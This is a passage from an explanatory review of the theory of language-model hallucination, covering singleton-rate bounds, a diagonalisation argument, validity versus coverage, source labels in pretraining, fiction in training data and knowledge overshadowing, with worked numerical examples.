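They also expect two other causes to raise error rates, which is plausible but not proved. The first is distribution shift. For example, a question such as whether a pound of feathers is heavier than a pound of lead may be rare in training and draw a wrong answer from some models. The theorem doesn't cover this because it assumes that prompts in use resemble prompts in training. The second is false training data, which the theorem's premises exclude.

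Some failures don't count as errors in this framework. If a user asks about phones and means landlines, an answer about mobile phones may be correct given the prompt alone. The framework also doesn't measure how wrong a response is, so a biography with one false sentence counts the same as one with twenty.

Kalai and colleagues write that hallucinations "originate simply as errors in binary classification", but the proof supports a weaker claim. It relates a model's error rate in judging statements to its error rate in generating them, and doesn't show that the first kind of error causes the second. In the club example, both kinds occur because the training text never mentions Cara's or Dev's birthday.

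### The computability argument

In *Hallucination is Inevitable*, Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) use no probabilities and treat a trained model as a computable function from one text to another, meaning a procedure that a computer can carry out and that always finishes. The truth is a second function that gives the single correct output for every input. The model trains on any finite number of correct examples. It counts as hallucinating if, at every stage of training, its output differs from the truth on at least one input.

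The proof uses diagonalisation, a method that Georg Cantor introduced to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. List the models, treating each stage of training as a separate model, and list all the possible questions. Then define the truth so that it contradicts each model on a different question. With three models and numerical answers, it might look like this:

| | Question 0 | Question 1 | Question 2 |
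|---|---|---|---|
| Model 0 | **4** | 7 | 1 |
| Model 1 | 2 | **2** | 9 |
| Model 2 | 5 | 0 | **3** |
| Truth | 5 | 3 | 4 |

Each true answer is the bold number above it plus one. Model 2 gets question 0 right, but every model gets at least one question wrong. If the true answer to each question instead differs from the answers of all the models listed up to that point, every model is wrong infinitely often. Model 2, for example, is then wrong about question 2 and every question after it. Since the list may consist of one model and its training stages, for every computable model there is some computable truth on which it is wrong infinitely often.

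The premise that models are computable is hard to dispute, because they run on computers. The requirement of a single correct output seems easier to dispute, because it counts a correct paraphrase as an error. In *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) prove a similar theorem without this requirement, allowing a set of acceptable answers to each question.

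The proof's weak point is its choice of truth, because it fixes the model first and then builds a truth to contradict it. Xu and colleagues argue that the result applies to real models because their formal world is part of the real world. But it shows only that each real model would be wrong under some possible truth. It doesn't show that the actual facts of chemistry or geography are such a truth, or that anyone would ever ask the questions on which the model fails. Xu and colleagues do identify natural problems that would take existing models too long to compute, but those results also depend on limits on running time, not just on the diagonal argument.

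They also limit the theorem to models that learn only from examples of inputs and correct outputs, and they say it does not apply when a model can consult a database, search engine or calculator. They acknowledge that their work offers little insight into probabilities.

### Infinitely many errors, however rare

The computability argument concerns the number of questions a model gets wrong, and even an infinite set of questions can have a tiny total probability. Suppose users ask question 1 half the time, question 2 a quarter of the time, question 3 an eighth of the time, and so on. A model that is right about the first 20 questions and wrong about all the others errs on infinitely many questions, but it gives a wrong answer less than once in a million times.

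Suzuki and colleagues turn this observation into a theorem. They show that one training procedure can make the probability of hallucination as small as we like, however often users ask each question and whatever the truth is, even if it isn't computable. The theorem assumes that every training answer is acceptable, that the training questions are drawn independently from the same distribution as users' questions, and that there are enough training questions.

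The procedure memorises every question and answer in the training data and returns an empty text for anything else. With enough data, it will have memorised nearly every question that users ask. An empty text counts as a hallucination under the formal definition unless it is an acceptable answer. In ordinary terms, though, it is an abstention, so the procedure never states a falsehood.

The amount of data needed can be absurdly large. With 26 letters and a space, there are more than 10²⁸ possible texts of up to 20 characters, and the general guarantee for questions of that length needs even more examples. Suzuki and colleagues show that no other procedure can do much better in the worst case without further assumptions about language. Although they don't propose memorisation as a way to build chatbots, they claim that when hallucination is a practical problem, the cause is the data or the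 algorithm, not the limit proved by the diagonal argument.

That claim is convincing, and it fits the singleton-rate theorems better than the papers' titles suggest. The memorising program fails only on questions absent from its training data, so its failure rate is at most the missing mass, which the singleton rate estimates. In theory the failure rate falls towards zero as the data grows, though in practice it may fall very slowly.

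Whether a very rare error is acceptable is a separate question. Suzuki and colleagues note that engineers routinely use data compression codes that fail on a set of inputs with negligible probability. A doctor asking about a drug dose might require a lower error rate.

### Validity and coverage

Another line of theory concerns what a model can learn from valid examples alone. *Language Generation in the Limit* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2024) describes a game in which an opponent picks a language, meaning any infinite set of texts, from a known and possibly infinite list of candidates. The opponent then reveals the language's texts one at a time, eventually including every one. After each, the algorithm must produce a new text, and it succeeds if, from some point on, all its texts belong to the language. It receives no feedback on its answers and no examples of invalid texts. When the game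 is applied to hallucination, the language stands for the set of true statements.

A version of one of their examples uses integers instead of texts. The candidates are all the integers, the integers from 0 up, the integers from −1 up, the integers from −2 up, and so on. Suppose the opponent has revealed every integer from −5 to 100. The hidden set could be the integers from −5 up, the integers from any lower integer up, or all the integers. If it is all the integers, no finite amount of data will settle this. But the algorithm can say 101, then 102, and continue upwards forever without an error.

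Identifying the hidden set and generating from it are therefore different problems. Mark Gold showed in 1967 that identification is impossible in general. Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove that generation is always possible if the candidates can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on and the algorithm can check whether a given text belongs to a given candidate.

*On Characterizations for Language Generation* (2024) summarises the algorithm. After n examples, it forms a chain of candidates that fit all the data so far, each contained in the one before, and generates from the narrowest one whose number is at most n. Eventually the true language joins the chain, and every later candidate lies inside it, so the output is valid. But the algorithm may generate from an ever smaller part of the language. In the integer example, a program that only counts upwards never produces −6, even if −6 is valid.

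Kleinberg and Mullainathan asked whether this loss of coverage is necessary. Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024), in *On the Limits of Language Generation*, show that it usually is. They replace the opponent with random draws from the true language and require the model's range, the set of texts it could produce, to match the unseen part of the language as the data grow. If identification is impossible for the list of candidates, no algorithm in a broad class can meet this requirement. The idea of the proof is that we could identify the true candidate from such a range. In the integer example, we could check whether the model can produce −6.

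The result depends on four premises, and later work has tested most of them.

- The list of candidates must be one for which identification is impossible. That is true of most lists that interest mathematicians, including some very simple ones. It is less clear what the list would be for facts about people and places.
- A program must be able to determine whether a model could ever produce a given text. Kalavasis and colleagues prove that this holds for any model that writes token by token, and they report that later work by Moses Charikar and Chirag Pabbaraju, among others, removed the premise.
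- Coverage must be complete. Allowing a finite number of omissions does not help an algorithm whose range eventually stops changing. But Kalavasis and colleagues also report that Jon Kleinberg and Fan Wei found an algorithm that eventually makes no errors and still covers a substantial part of the language.
- The model sees only valid examples. If it also sees invalid ones, labelled as such, it can achieve both validity and full coverage for any list that can be numbered. Kalavasis and colleagues take this as theoretical support for human feedback in post-training.

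The trade-off doesn't give an error rate either, because it concerns which statements a model can produce, not how often it produces them. A false statement with a probability of one in a billion violates validity just as much as one that appears in half of all answers. Most language models give every text some positive probability, so, as Kalai and Vempala note, they trivially hallucinate with positive probability. In this theory's terms, they have complete coverage and no validity. Kalavasis and colleagues leave open the more practical question of how much of the truth a model must miss if we tolerate a given rate of hallucination.

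### Is hallucination inevitable?

Xu and colleagues conclude that nobody can eliminate hallucination from language models in the real world. The survey *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) repeats this result, describes hallucination as an innate limitation, and infers that developers should try to reduce and manage it rather than eliminate it.

Kalai and colleagues answer with a counterexample. Their program has a table of questions and answers, including one for the chemical symbol for gold, and a calculator for well-formed sums such as 3 + 8. It answers "I don't know" to everything else. If the table is correct and the calculator works, the program never hallucinates.

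This program doesn't contradict the Is-It-Valid theorem, because it is badly miscalibrated. Suppose the source of the training text answers every question, and the table covers 40% of them, weighted by how often they come up. The program gives every reply probability 1, so all its output lies above the threshold, compared with 40% of the source's answers. The difference of 0.6 is its miscalibration, which is large enough to cancel the bound. The program also fits the trade-off between validity and coverage, since it stays valid by omitting most true statements.

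The computability argument seems to forbid such a program, but it relies on a formal definition of hallucination that differs from the usual one. Under the definition of Xu and colleagues, "I don't know" is an error whenever the truth is something else, so the table hallucinates constantly. Most people would not call that hallucination, and Xu and colleagues themselves say elsewhere in the paper that a model that never answers never hallucinates. They add that a model that does answer unseen questions will hallucinate in some formal world, but this implies little about the actual one. The calculator answers sums that nobody entered in the table, and its answer that 3 + 8 is 11 is correct in the actual world even though it is wrong in some formal world.

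So the claim that every language model must hallucinate is false if any program that maps questions to answers counts as a language model. Such a program can avoid hallucinating by answering only from a fixed list, though it would not be broadly useful. Without further premises about the data, calibration or coverage, none of these theorems proves that a model cannot be both broadly useful and free of hallucination.

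The table can decide when to abstain by checking whether a question is on its list. A model that answers open questions has to estimate whether its answer is right, which is the Is-It-Valid problem again. Abstaining more readily can reduce its falsehoods, but if its estimates are poor, it will also withhold many correct answers.

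## Ambiguous documents and documents that mix claims

The singleton-rate theorem assumes that each training document contains at most one claim and that every claim is clearly true or false. Real documents violate these assumptions in at least four ways.

- Several true facts share a document. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models on invented biographies with six facts each. In one, Anya Briar Forger was born on 2 October 1996, grew up in Princeton, attended MIT, studied communications and worked for Meta in Menlo Park.
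- True and false claims stand side by side. An obituary may give the right birthplace and the wrong year of birth.
- Fiction, satire or reported speech has the wording of fact. Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, contrast biographies of Apple's Tim Cook with the meme "Tim doesn't cook anymore".
- A sentence has two readings. "Baker told Hill that he had won the prize" leaves open which of them won.

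### How training treats unmarked text

Pretraining penalises a model for giving the next token a low probability, and it does this the same way for a novel as for an encyclopedia. No label marks a sentence as asserted, quoted or invented. The surrounding text often gives clues, which a model has to use to predict well. For example, "Once upon a time" changes which words are likely to follow.

A short question may contain no such clue. The model's answer then blends the kinds of text that the question could have come from:

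P(answer | prompt) = sum over sources of P(source | prompt) × P(answer | prompt, source)

Suppose local histories say that a village was founded in 1702, and a novel set there says 1650. If 30% of the training text that fits the prompt comes from the novel, a calibrated base model will answer 1650 about 30% of the time. This error can occur even if both dates appear hundreds of times in training.

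Cutting long documents into pieces can remove clues even during training. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi, 2025) used sequences of 4,096 tokens. A 100,000-word novel would fill at least 25 of these, and only the first would include the title page.

A model makes no error if it just repeats a sentence that has two readings, but it can make one when it rephrases the sentence or answers a question that depends on which reading is correct. The theory of Kalai and Vempala cannot represent this case because it assigns each document at most one claim. For borderline cases, such as references that differ only in an author's middle name, they suggest leaving the minor variations out of the set of claims. This keeps true and false claims clearly separate, but the bound then doesn't cover the claims left out.

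### Does putting several facts in one document lower hallucination?

Kalai and Vempala say that more notation would generalise their premise of one claim per document, but also that their bounds might not hold if documents contain several facts. These remarks seem to conflict, and whether both can be right depends on which part of the proof is in question.

The Good–Turing part of the argument still holds when documents contain several claims. Suppose every document states k different facts, and a certain fact appears in a share q of documents. Across n documents, that fact adds q(1 − q)ⁿ⁻¹/k to the expected singleton rate and q(1 − q)ⁿ/k to the expected missing mass, where both are shares of claims. As before, the two differ only by a factor of 1 − q. The estimate may be less precise than one based on the same number of separately sampled claims, because each document's claims are sampled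 together. A million documents with six claims each may give no more precision than a million separately sampled claims.

Regularity, the premise that the training text gives no clue about which unseen claims are true, is more likely to fail. Allen-Zhu and Li chose most attributes in their biographies independently, so one person's university gives no information about anyone's birthday. For such facts, the argument should apply to each claim separately. But they set each person's city of work to the location of the employer's headquarters. A model that has learned that Meta employees work in Menlo Park can give the right city for someone whose employer appeared in training but whose city did not.

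Treating each document as one large claim doesn't make the theorem apply either. A model that has learned 100 unrelated facts can combine them into 4,950 different true documents of two facts each, and most of these may never have appeared in training. The model can then easily produce unseen true documents, which the theorem's regularity condition rules out.

So the two remarks are compatible. Extra notation is enough when the claims in a document are uninformative about unseen claims, but the bound can fail when they are informative. A proof that stated this condition would settle the theoretical question. An experiment could settle the practical question by training two models on the same facts, each repeated equally often, with one fact per document for one model and six for the other. If the two models made false claims at equal rates, at equal miscalibration, when the facts were independent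 but not when they were related, the difference would be due to the relations between facts rather than the number of facts per document.

Kalai and colleagues expect, but have not proved, that flawed training data raise error rates, and they count half-truths and partly correct statements among the flaws. This expectation concerns documents that mix truth with falsehood, so it doesn't conflict with the suggestion that several true facts might help.

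### Errors per claim and errors per text

When texts make several claims each, the error rate depends on whether one counts false claims or texts that contain at least one. Kalai and colleagues count a text as a hallucination if it contains one or more plausible falsehoods. If a text makes five independent claims, each with a 10% chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one falsehood is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%.

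Errors are often correlated. A model may have learned everything about one person and nothing about another, so its mistakes are concentrated in texts about the second. The table shows how many texts contain a falsehood when 10% of all claims are wrong.

| Claims per text | Errors always together | Errors independent | Errors never together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 5 | 10% | 41% | 50% |
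| 10 | 10% | 65% | 100% |

The gap between the two rates therefore helps identify the cause. If a model's false biographies are wrong in every detail, the people are probably missing from its training text. Scattered errors suggest that the model learned about the people but lost or confused some details.

Error rates per claim and per text can both mislead when comparing models. If a model adds five obvious truths to its five risky claims, its error rate per claim falls from 10% to 5%, while the rate per text stays at 41%. Shorter answers can lower the rate per text without making any claim more reliable. The film experiment by Miao and Kearns used whole records as its unit, so a record with the right cast and the wrong year counted as entirely false.

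The choice of unit also affects the lower bounds. The Is-It-Valid bound, which relates errors in judging texts to errors in generating them, subtracts the ratio of valid texts to erroneous ones. With the values that Allen-Zhu and Li used, there are more than 100 trillion possible biographies for one name in a fixed format, and only one is right. This ratio is therefore negligible, but the resulting bound counts a text as an error even if only one detail is wrong.

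### Do models learn which sources to believe?

Mixed training text would matter less if models learned to discount unreliable sources. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* by replacing the names of famous people with random strings. They fine-tuned a model with 2.8 billion parameters on questions and answers about these people, along with separate definitions linking each string to a person. Each definition began with one of two random tags, one used only for definitions that agreed with the answers and the other only for definitions that did not.

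They then trained the model on definitions of new strings, without questions. Afterwards, it answered questions about the new strings more accurately when their definitions had carried the reliable tag. The difference was small but statistically clear over 20 runs, and it grew with model size. The model predicted the text of both kinds of definition about equally well, so it had not memorised one kind better.

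The model still absorbed some of the unreliable definitions. When asked directly who a string stood for, it also did better with a tag it had never seen than with the reliable tag. Krasheninnikov and colleagues could not explain this, and the order reversed when they trained on all the data at once. So the experiment shows that models can learn to treat sources differently, but not that they learn to judge reliably which ones to trust.

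*Taken out of context* (2023) reports a similar test in which two news sources gave conflicting descriptions of fictitious chatbots. Unattributed examples in the training data showed which source was more reliable, and the fine-tuned models learned to give that source's answers. Both experiments placed the source next to the statement, which makes the pattern much easier to find than it is on the web. When Krasheninnikov and colleagues weakened the link between tag and reliability, the effect shrank.

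Evidence from ordinary pretraining is less direct. In *Trusted Source Alignment in Large Language Models* (2023), Bashlovkina, Kuang and colleagues tested Google's PaLM-2 on claims from fact-checking articles. As model size increased, agreement with trusted publishers rose from near chance to as much as 80%, with true and false claims weighted equally. The larger models may have learned which sources are reliable, or they may just have learned more facts.

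Models also apply their preferences inconsistently when a prompt names the source. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) found that 13 open models favoured governments and newspapers over individuals and social media, but repeating a claim from the less credible source could reverse this preference. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026) describes a benchmark, Learn2Discern, that separates misjudging a source's reliability from judging it correctly but failing to use that judgement. In *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026), two models moved towards a predictor's answer even when the prompt gave the predictor's accuracy as 0%, which seems to fit the second failure.

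### Labelling sources during training

Developers can supply the missing information by putting a label before each document. Allen-Zhu and Li tested this on biographies mixed with seven times as much junk text. When each useful fact appeared 100 times in training, the junk cut the amount of useful knowledge a model could store by a factor of 20. Adding a special token to the start of every useful document reduced the loss to a factor of two, although nothing in the training explained what the token meant. When each fact appeared 1,000 times, the loss without a label was a factor of 1.3, so the junk did more harm to the rarer facts.

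*A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) reports more encouraging results for large models. Adding junk documents made a model with 15 million parameters worse at predicting ordinary text, but the harm disappeared as models grew. In one condition, about 90% of the documents were shuffled words. However, the tests measured text prediction rather than stored facts, and shuffled words are easier to recognise than well-written satire.

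Gao and colleagues labelled real web pages with their site addresses, then removed the labels for the last 10% of training so that the model would also work without them. A 1.6-billion-parameter model trained this way matched the average score of a standard model on ten tests while using a third less data. It scored 38.5 on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, against 35.2 for a standard model trained on the same amount of data. But the standard model reached 37.8 with either more data or better-filtered data, and Gao and colleagues trained each model only once, so this is weak evidence that labels reduce falsehoods.

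Labels had a clearer effect when Gao and colleagues put them in the prompt. The model scored 60.9% on a test of common-sense questions when the prompt included the address of a trivia site, and 53.6% when it included the address of the message board 4chan. Their experiments with scrambled addresses suggest that labels mainly help a model group documents by source. A label doesn't have to mark a source as reliable, because the model can learn what kind of text appears with that label.

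Fan and colleagues found that site addresses sped up training, but educational quality scores and labels for topic and format did not. The average test score rose from 46.7 to 47.8 with five worked examples in the prompt, but only from 46.7 to 46.9 with none. They could not reproduce the benefit that Gao and colleagues reported from removing labels at the end of training, possibly because the two studies used different data, models and tests.

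The weak results with short prompts are a problem for anyone who hopes that labels will prevent hallucinations, since many users just type a question. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) reports the same difficulty in experiments with artificial languages. Models trained with labels were worse at inferring a text's hidden characteristics from short prompts but caught up when prompts were longer. They presumably got less practice at inferring these characteristics because the labels supplied them during training. *Beyond URLs* (2025) tests placing labels after the document, so that the model has to predict them from the text.

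At least one large released model was trained with such labels. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) reports that the developers put the content type, language, domain and source before each training example. Their stated reason was to make training more efficient, not to reduce hallucinations.

### Fiction and invented facts

Removing fiction would avoid some confusion, but fiction also teaches models about language. *Generative AI & Fictionality* (2026) trained two versions of BERT, an older language model, on 2 billion words each. Training on fiction improved predictions of some words in Wikipedia articles, including "you" and "could".

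Obscure fiction may mislead models more than famous fiction does. *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2025) classes claims about fictional places, such as Quahog, Rhode Island, as neither true nor false, and notes that models may recognise many of them from training. An obscure invented event, described in the style of a news report, gives a model far fewer clues that it is fictional.

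Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) show in *Believe It or Not* that training on invented documents that look factual can give a model false beliefs. They fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 synthetic documents that supported one false claim, in forms such as news articles and textbooks, plus 40,000 ordinary web pages. A model trained to believe that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F used the wrong temperature in related tasks. In most categories of claim, the false beliefs persisted even when the researchers told the model in a prompt that its recent training had included something false.

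The result depended strongly on how plausible the claim was. Beliefs that contradict basic science, such as a false law of gravity, held up less well under scrutiny. The model trained on that law used it to solve physics problems, even though it identified the law as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. The training used tens of thousands of documents about one claim, far more than most satire provides, so the size of the effect in ordinary pretraining is uncertain.

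Labels can also make a model more likely to treat false statements as true. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) describes fine-tuning a model on documents that each began with a tagged statement of the fact they supported. The more facts the training covered, the more often the model treated new false statements as true when they were presented in the same way.

### Isolating this cause

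The decisive test of whether missing marks cause false answers is to train two models on the same documents, but mark which statements are asserted, quoted or invented in only one model's copy. A third model should be trained with random marks, to check whether extra tokens have an effect of their own. All three would then answer the same questions, without marks. If the model trained with correct marks gave fewer false answers than the other two, this would identify the missing marks as a cause. *FictionalQA* (Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues, 2025) provides suitable web-like documents about fictional events, with questions and answers about them. Allen-Zhu and Li's experiment with a special token is close to this design, but it measured stored knowledge rather than false answers.

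The singleton bound is proved for documents that each contain one claim, and it should extend to documents with several unrelated claims. Fan and colleagues cite a proof that helpful context during training can greatly reduce the number of examples a model needs, but the proof doesn't give a hallucination rate. The effects of fiction and of documents that mix truth with falsehood are known only from experiments, and this section cites no experiments on sentences with two readings.

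## Facts that overlap

Related claims threaten the singleton bound more than unrelated ones do. Kalai and Vempala list overlapping facts among the limitations of their work. Three relations between facts matter here.

- Implication. If Alexa Wilkins ate a tuna sandwich at Salumeria last Tuesday, she has eaten at Salumeria.
- Exclusion. If that was her lunch on Tuesday, she did not have soup across town for the same lunch.
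- Correlation. If she has eaten there on each of the last twenty Tuesdays, she will probably be there next Tuesday too.

### What each relation does to the bound

All three affect the bound through regularity. The relaxed version subtracts 3re^(−s)/δ, where r measures how the most likely unseen claim compares with the average one.

Let q be the chance that the likeliest unseen claim is true, given the training text. Facts are scarce enough that the average unseen claim has a chance of at most e^(−s). So r is at least q/e^(−s), and the formula subtracts at least 3q/δ. Once q reaches δ/3, the formula subtracts at least 1, which makes the bound empty. With δ = 0.1, one unseen claim with a 3.4% chance of being true is enough to make it empty.

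The text never states that Wilkins has eaten at Salumeria but does imply it, so q is 1 and the formula subtracts more than 1 for any value of δ. We can fix this by counting a claim as seen whenever a document implies it. The version of the theorem for several kinds of fact allows this, because we can read both a full lunch record and a person-restaurant pair off the same document. Regularity must still hold within each kind of fact.

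Exclusion does much less damage to the argument. Kalai and Vempala describe a world in which each person has exactly one lunch per date, with the food and place chosen at random. Once the text records a lunch, every other claim about that lunch has zero probability. This lowers the average probability of unseen claims, so claims about unrecorded lunches look unusually likely by comparison, and r can be as large as the number of people times the number of dates. But any one claim about an unrecorded lunch is still unlikely to be true, and the underlying proof depends on that probability rather than on r, so exclusion inflates r without weakening the argument. The 2025 theorem includes exclusion in its setup, since each prompt has a single correct answer.

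Correlation is the serious case, because habits raise q itself.

### One set of lunches, two singleton rates

Suppose the training text contains 10,000 lunch records, 50 for each of 200 people. Each record appears once and gives a person, a dish, a restaurant and a date. Each person eats at five restaurants equally often, so there are ten records for each person-restaurant pair.

| What counts as one fact | Different facts | Facts that appear once | Singleton rate |
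|---|---|---|---|
| Person, dish, restaurant and date | 10,000 | 10,000 | 100% |
| Person and restaurant | 1,000 | 0 | 0% |

Both rates are correct, because the next record will almost certainly describe a new lunch but pair a person with a restaurant where the text has already placed them. The singleton rate depends on how much detail we include in a fact, so a figure such as "20% of facts are singletons" means little unless we say what counts as a fact. The useful level of detail is the one at which people ask questions. A model trained on these records could answer "Where does she usually eat?" perfectly and still invent most of what it says about her lunch on a particular Tuesday.

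For the same records, the table shows how the bound for full records changes with what the text reveals about each person's habits. Suppose the town has 100 restaurants with 50 dishes each, and the source covers so many lunches that repeats are rare. The table assumes a perfectly calibrated model and δ = 0.1, which makes the sample-size term about 0.05. The last column gives the share of false records if a model writes about unrecorded dates and always picks among the most likely options.

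| What the text reveals about each person | Chance of the likeliest unseen record | Floor from the theorem | False share of best guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| No habits | 1 in 5,000 | 94% | 99.98% |
| Five usual restaurants | 1 in 250 | 83% | 99.6% |
| Five usual restaurants, one usual dish at each | 1 in 5 | none | 80% |
| The same dish at the same restaurant every day | nearly 1 | none | nearly 0% |

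When people eat predictably, the theorem may guarantee nothing, but the error rate can still be high, as in the third row, where four guesses in five are wrong. The proof treats every unseen claim as if it were as likely as the most likely one, to allow for a model that writes only about that claim. One person with very predictable eating habits among the 200 would therefore remove the guarantee for the whole group.

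Kalai and Vempala deal with this by excluding claims about people who eat the same lunch every day. They add that a model might well hallucinate less if there were many such people, because it could learn their patterns.

### When a common fact displaces a rarer one

Overlap can also make a model get a fact wrong even when its training text states it. In *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) asked the chatbot Qwen for a very famous African researcher in machine learning, and it named Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian. They call this knowledge overshadowing. The model answers as if the question asked only for a "machine learning researcher" and ignores the word "African".

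To measure the effect, they built pairs of statement sets that share most of their wording but have different answers. In one example, five invented events took place in Dubai and one in Istanbul, and every question asked where the event happened. Overshadowing occurs if the model answers "Dubai" for the Istanbul event. Their measure is the relative hallucination rate:

R = P(common answer | rarer prompt) / P(common answer | common prompt)

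If a model says "Dubai" for 60% of Istanbul events and for 90% of Dubai events, R is 0.67.

Zhang and colleagues trained models from scratch on strings of randomly chosen tokens, so no earlier knowledge could interfere. They varied three quantities, one at a time:

- P, the number of common statements for each rarer one, from 2 to 100.
- L, the length of the shared wording plus the distinguishing words, divided by the length of the distinguishing words, from 1 to 100.
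- S, the number of parameters, from 160 million to 13 billion.

When P or L was not the quantity under test, they held it at 5. R rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of each:

R = α log(P/P₀), R = β log(L/L₀), R = γ log(S/S₀)

The Greek letters and the values with a zero are fitted constants. Because R rises with the logarithm of the number of common statements, going from 2 to 20 should raise it as much as going from 5 to 50. The law can hold only over a limited range, because a logarithm grows without limit and a probability cannot exceed 1.

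Zhang and colleagues then used the fitted law to predict R for models fine-tuned on invented facts about times, places, logic and other subjects. The average relative error was 8.0%, so a typical prediction for a true rate of 50% would miss by about four percentage points. In these data the rarer set always had one statement while the common set had between 2 and 100, so competition from the common fact is a better explanation than scarcity alone.

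Their remedy provides further evidence. It computes the probabilities of possible answers twice, once with the full question and once with the distinguishing word hidden, and lowers the scores of answers that remain likely without that word. On random-token statements, this raised Llama-2-7b-chat's share of exactly correct answers from 20.8% to 46.8%. Changing how a model picks its words can't add facts to it, so the model must have stored many of the answers it had failed to give.

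*PretrainRL* (2026) argues that pretraining weights facts by their frequency, which encourages a shortcut that favors the common ones. This could explain why a stored fact stays weak. A model that ignores the words distinguishing two facts and learns only how often each answer occurs loses an average of 0.92 bits per statement when one fact is twice as common as the other, but only 0.08 bits when it is 100 times as common. Still, the loss is lowest when the model gets both facts right. A calibrated model has to guess about facts it has never seen, but the pretraining objective doesn't require it to displace a fact it has seen, so overshadowing is a result of incomplete learning.

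Zhang and colleagues also give a mathematical account, in which a bound on the model's errors about the common facts tightens as those facts are stated more often and the shared wording gets longer. The bound doesn't cover the rarer facts, so the idea that better generalisation leads to more overshadowing remains a hypothesis.

### Overshadowing in ordinary models

The evidence from natural text is thinner. Zhang and colleagues questioned OLMo, a model whose training text is public, and compared its answers with counts from that text. When asked who was not a theoretical physicist known for the theory of relativity, OLMo answered Albert Einstein, and when asked for outstanding female AI scientists, it included two men. But in the second case they counted 431 mentions of the common combination and none of the rarer one, so a missing fact explains the error just as well as overshadowing does.

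*Popular but Wrong* (2025) examined models' wrong answers. About 40–70% named something more popular than the right answer, and 20–40% named something that appears alongside the subject of the question more often than the right answer does. The first figure is weak evidence that popularity causes errors, since a wrong answer picked at random would be more popular than the right one about half the time. The second suggests that a stronger association with the subject accounts for a minority of errors.

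These errors also tend to affect different subjects from errors caused by missing facts. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) found that in Llama-3-8B, hallucinations driven by association arose mainly on popular subjects and made up only about 1% of cases in the least popular group. A warning attached to obscure subjects would therefore miss most of them. *ActiShade* (2026) reports that when a question takes several steps, a model may ignore one condition, search for the wrong thing and carry the error forward.

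The effect of model size is disputed. Zhang and colleagues conclude that larger models overshadow more because they compress rare facts into common patterns. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked 16 models with 1 to 405 billion parameters for scholarly references on 24 topics. Reference accuracy rose with the logarithm of model size and the logarithm of the number of works on the topic, which together explained 60% of the variation. They too describe interference between stored facts, but in their account a larger model has more room to keep facts apart.

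The results conflict partly because the measures differ. R measures one kind of error relative to success on the common fact, so a small model that has learned neither fact can have a low R and still be wrong nearly every time. Smith and colleagues measure overall accuracy. As a model grows, it could become more accurate while overshadowing causes a larger share of its remaining errors. Nobody has measured both quantities on the same models, so the fitted law does not yet show that larger models hallucinate more.

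### Confident guesses from a pattern

A model can use habits and surnames to guess facts it hasn't learned about a person. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025) varied the strength of such a clue in *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*. They invented 20,000 people with six attributes each, such as birth city and employer, and linked surnames to particular attributes. A person had the attribute linked to their surname with probability ρ, and a random one otherwise. The researchers pretrained models on 10,000 of these people, with 50 descriptions of each. They then fine-tuned the models to answer questions about people covered in pretraining and to say "I don't know" about anyone else.

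As ρ rose, the models recalled fewer facts about known people and declined fewer questions about strangers. Models with a billion parameters did no better in this respect than models with 100 million. The known people had each appeared in 50 descriptions, so missing facts can't explain the loss of recall.

Overshadowing does not explain all of this, however. At ρ = 0.9, a model that answered from the surname alone would be right at least 90% of the time about a linked attribute. Ignoring the exceptions could therefore lower recall by at most ten percentage points, and any larger fall needs another explanation. Similarly, if the strangers followed the same pattern, most of the answers that replaced "I don't know" would have been true, so hallucinations would have risen by less than refusals fell.

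The errors that remain are hard to spot. Wang and colleagues put factual questions to GPT-5 and three other models and grouped the questions by how often the subject and the model's answer appear in the same Wikipedia articles. When the two appeared together more often, the models were more confident and more often repeated the same answer across ten attempts, even when it was wrong. Wang and colleagues also prove that a simplified learner that generalises well will be confident about unseen cases wherever a pattern is strong. In the setting they analyse, the pattern holds 99% of the time, so high confidence is justified, but it doesn't help identify the 1% of cases where the pattern fails.

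### Atomic and composite facts

A rule is the strongest form of overlap, because it makes some facts certain given others. In *Learning Rules, Memorizing Facts*, Xu, Guo and colleagues (2026) study a world built from rules and facts. (This is Gengze Xu, not the Xu of the computability argument.) Atomic facts, such as "Alice's father is Bob" and "Bob's mother is Carol", don't follow from any rule. Composite facts, such as "Carol is Alice's grandmother", follow from atomic facts and a rule. In the terms used so far, atomic facts are arbitrary and composite facts are systematic.

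In their model, chance picks which atomic claims are true and, separately, which rules hold. The information that a trained model retains about its training data then splits exactly into three parts: information about the rules, information about the atomic facts once the rules are known, and information about which facts happened to be in the training set. If the total cannot exceed C, whatever goes to one part is unavailable to the others. For a model that accepts every true atomic claim, when true claims are very scarce among plausible ones, they prove that

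share of false atomic claims accepted ≥ exp(−(C − C_rule − C_gen)/n₁)

n₁ is the number of atomic facts, C_rule is the least information needed to recover the rules as reliably as the model does, and C_gen is the least information the model must hold about which examples were chosen for training, given the gap between its training and test performance. With 1,000 atomic facts and a budget of 5,000 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits), a model that learns no rules and has a C_gen of zero must accept at least 0.7% of false claims. If the rules take 2,000 nats, the minimum rises to 5%. Without rules, the bound becomes the information floor that *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (2026) derives for random facts.

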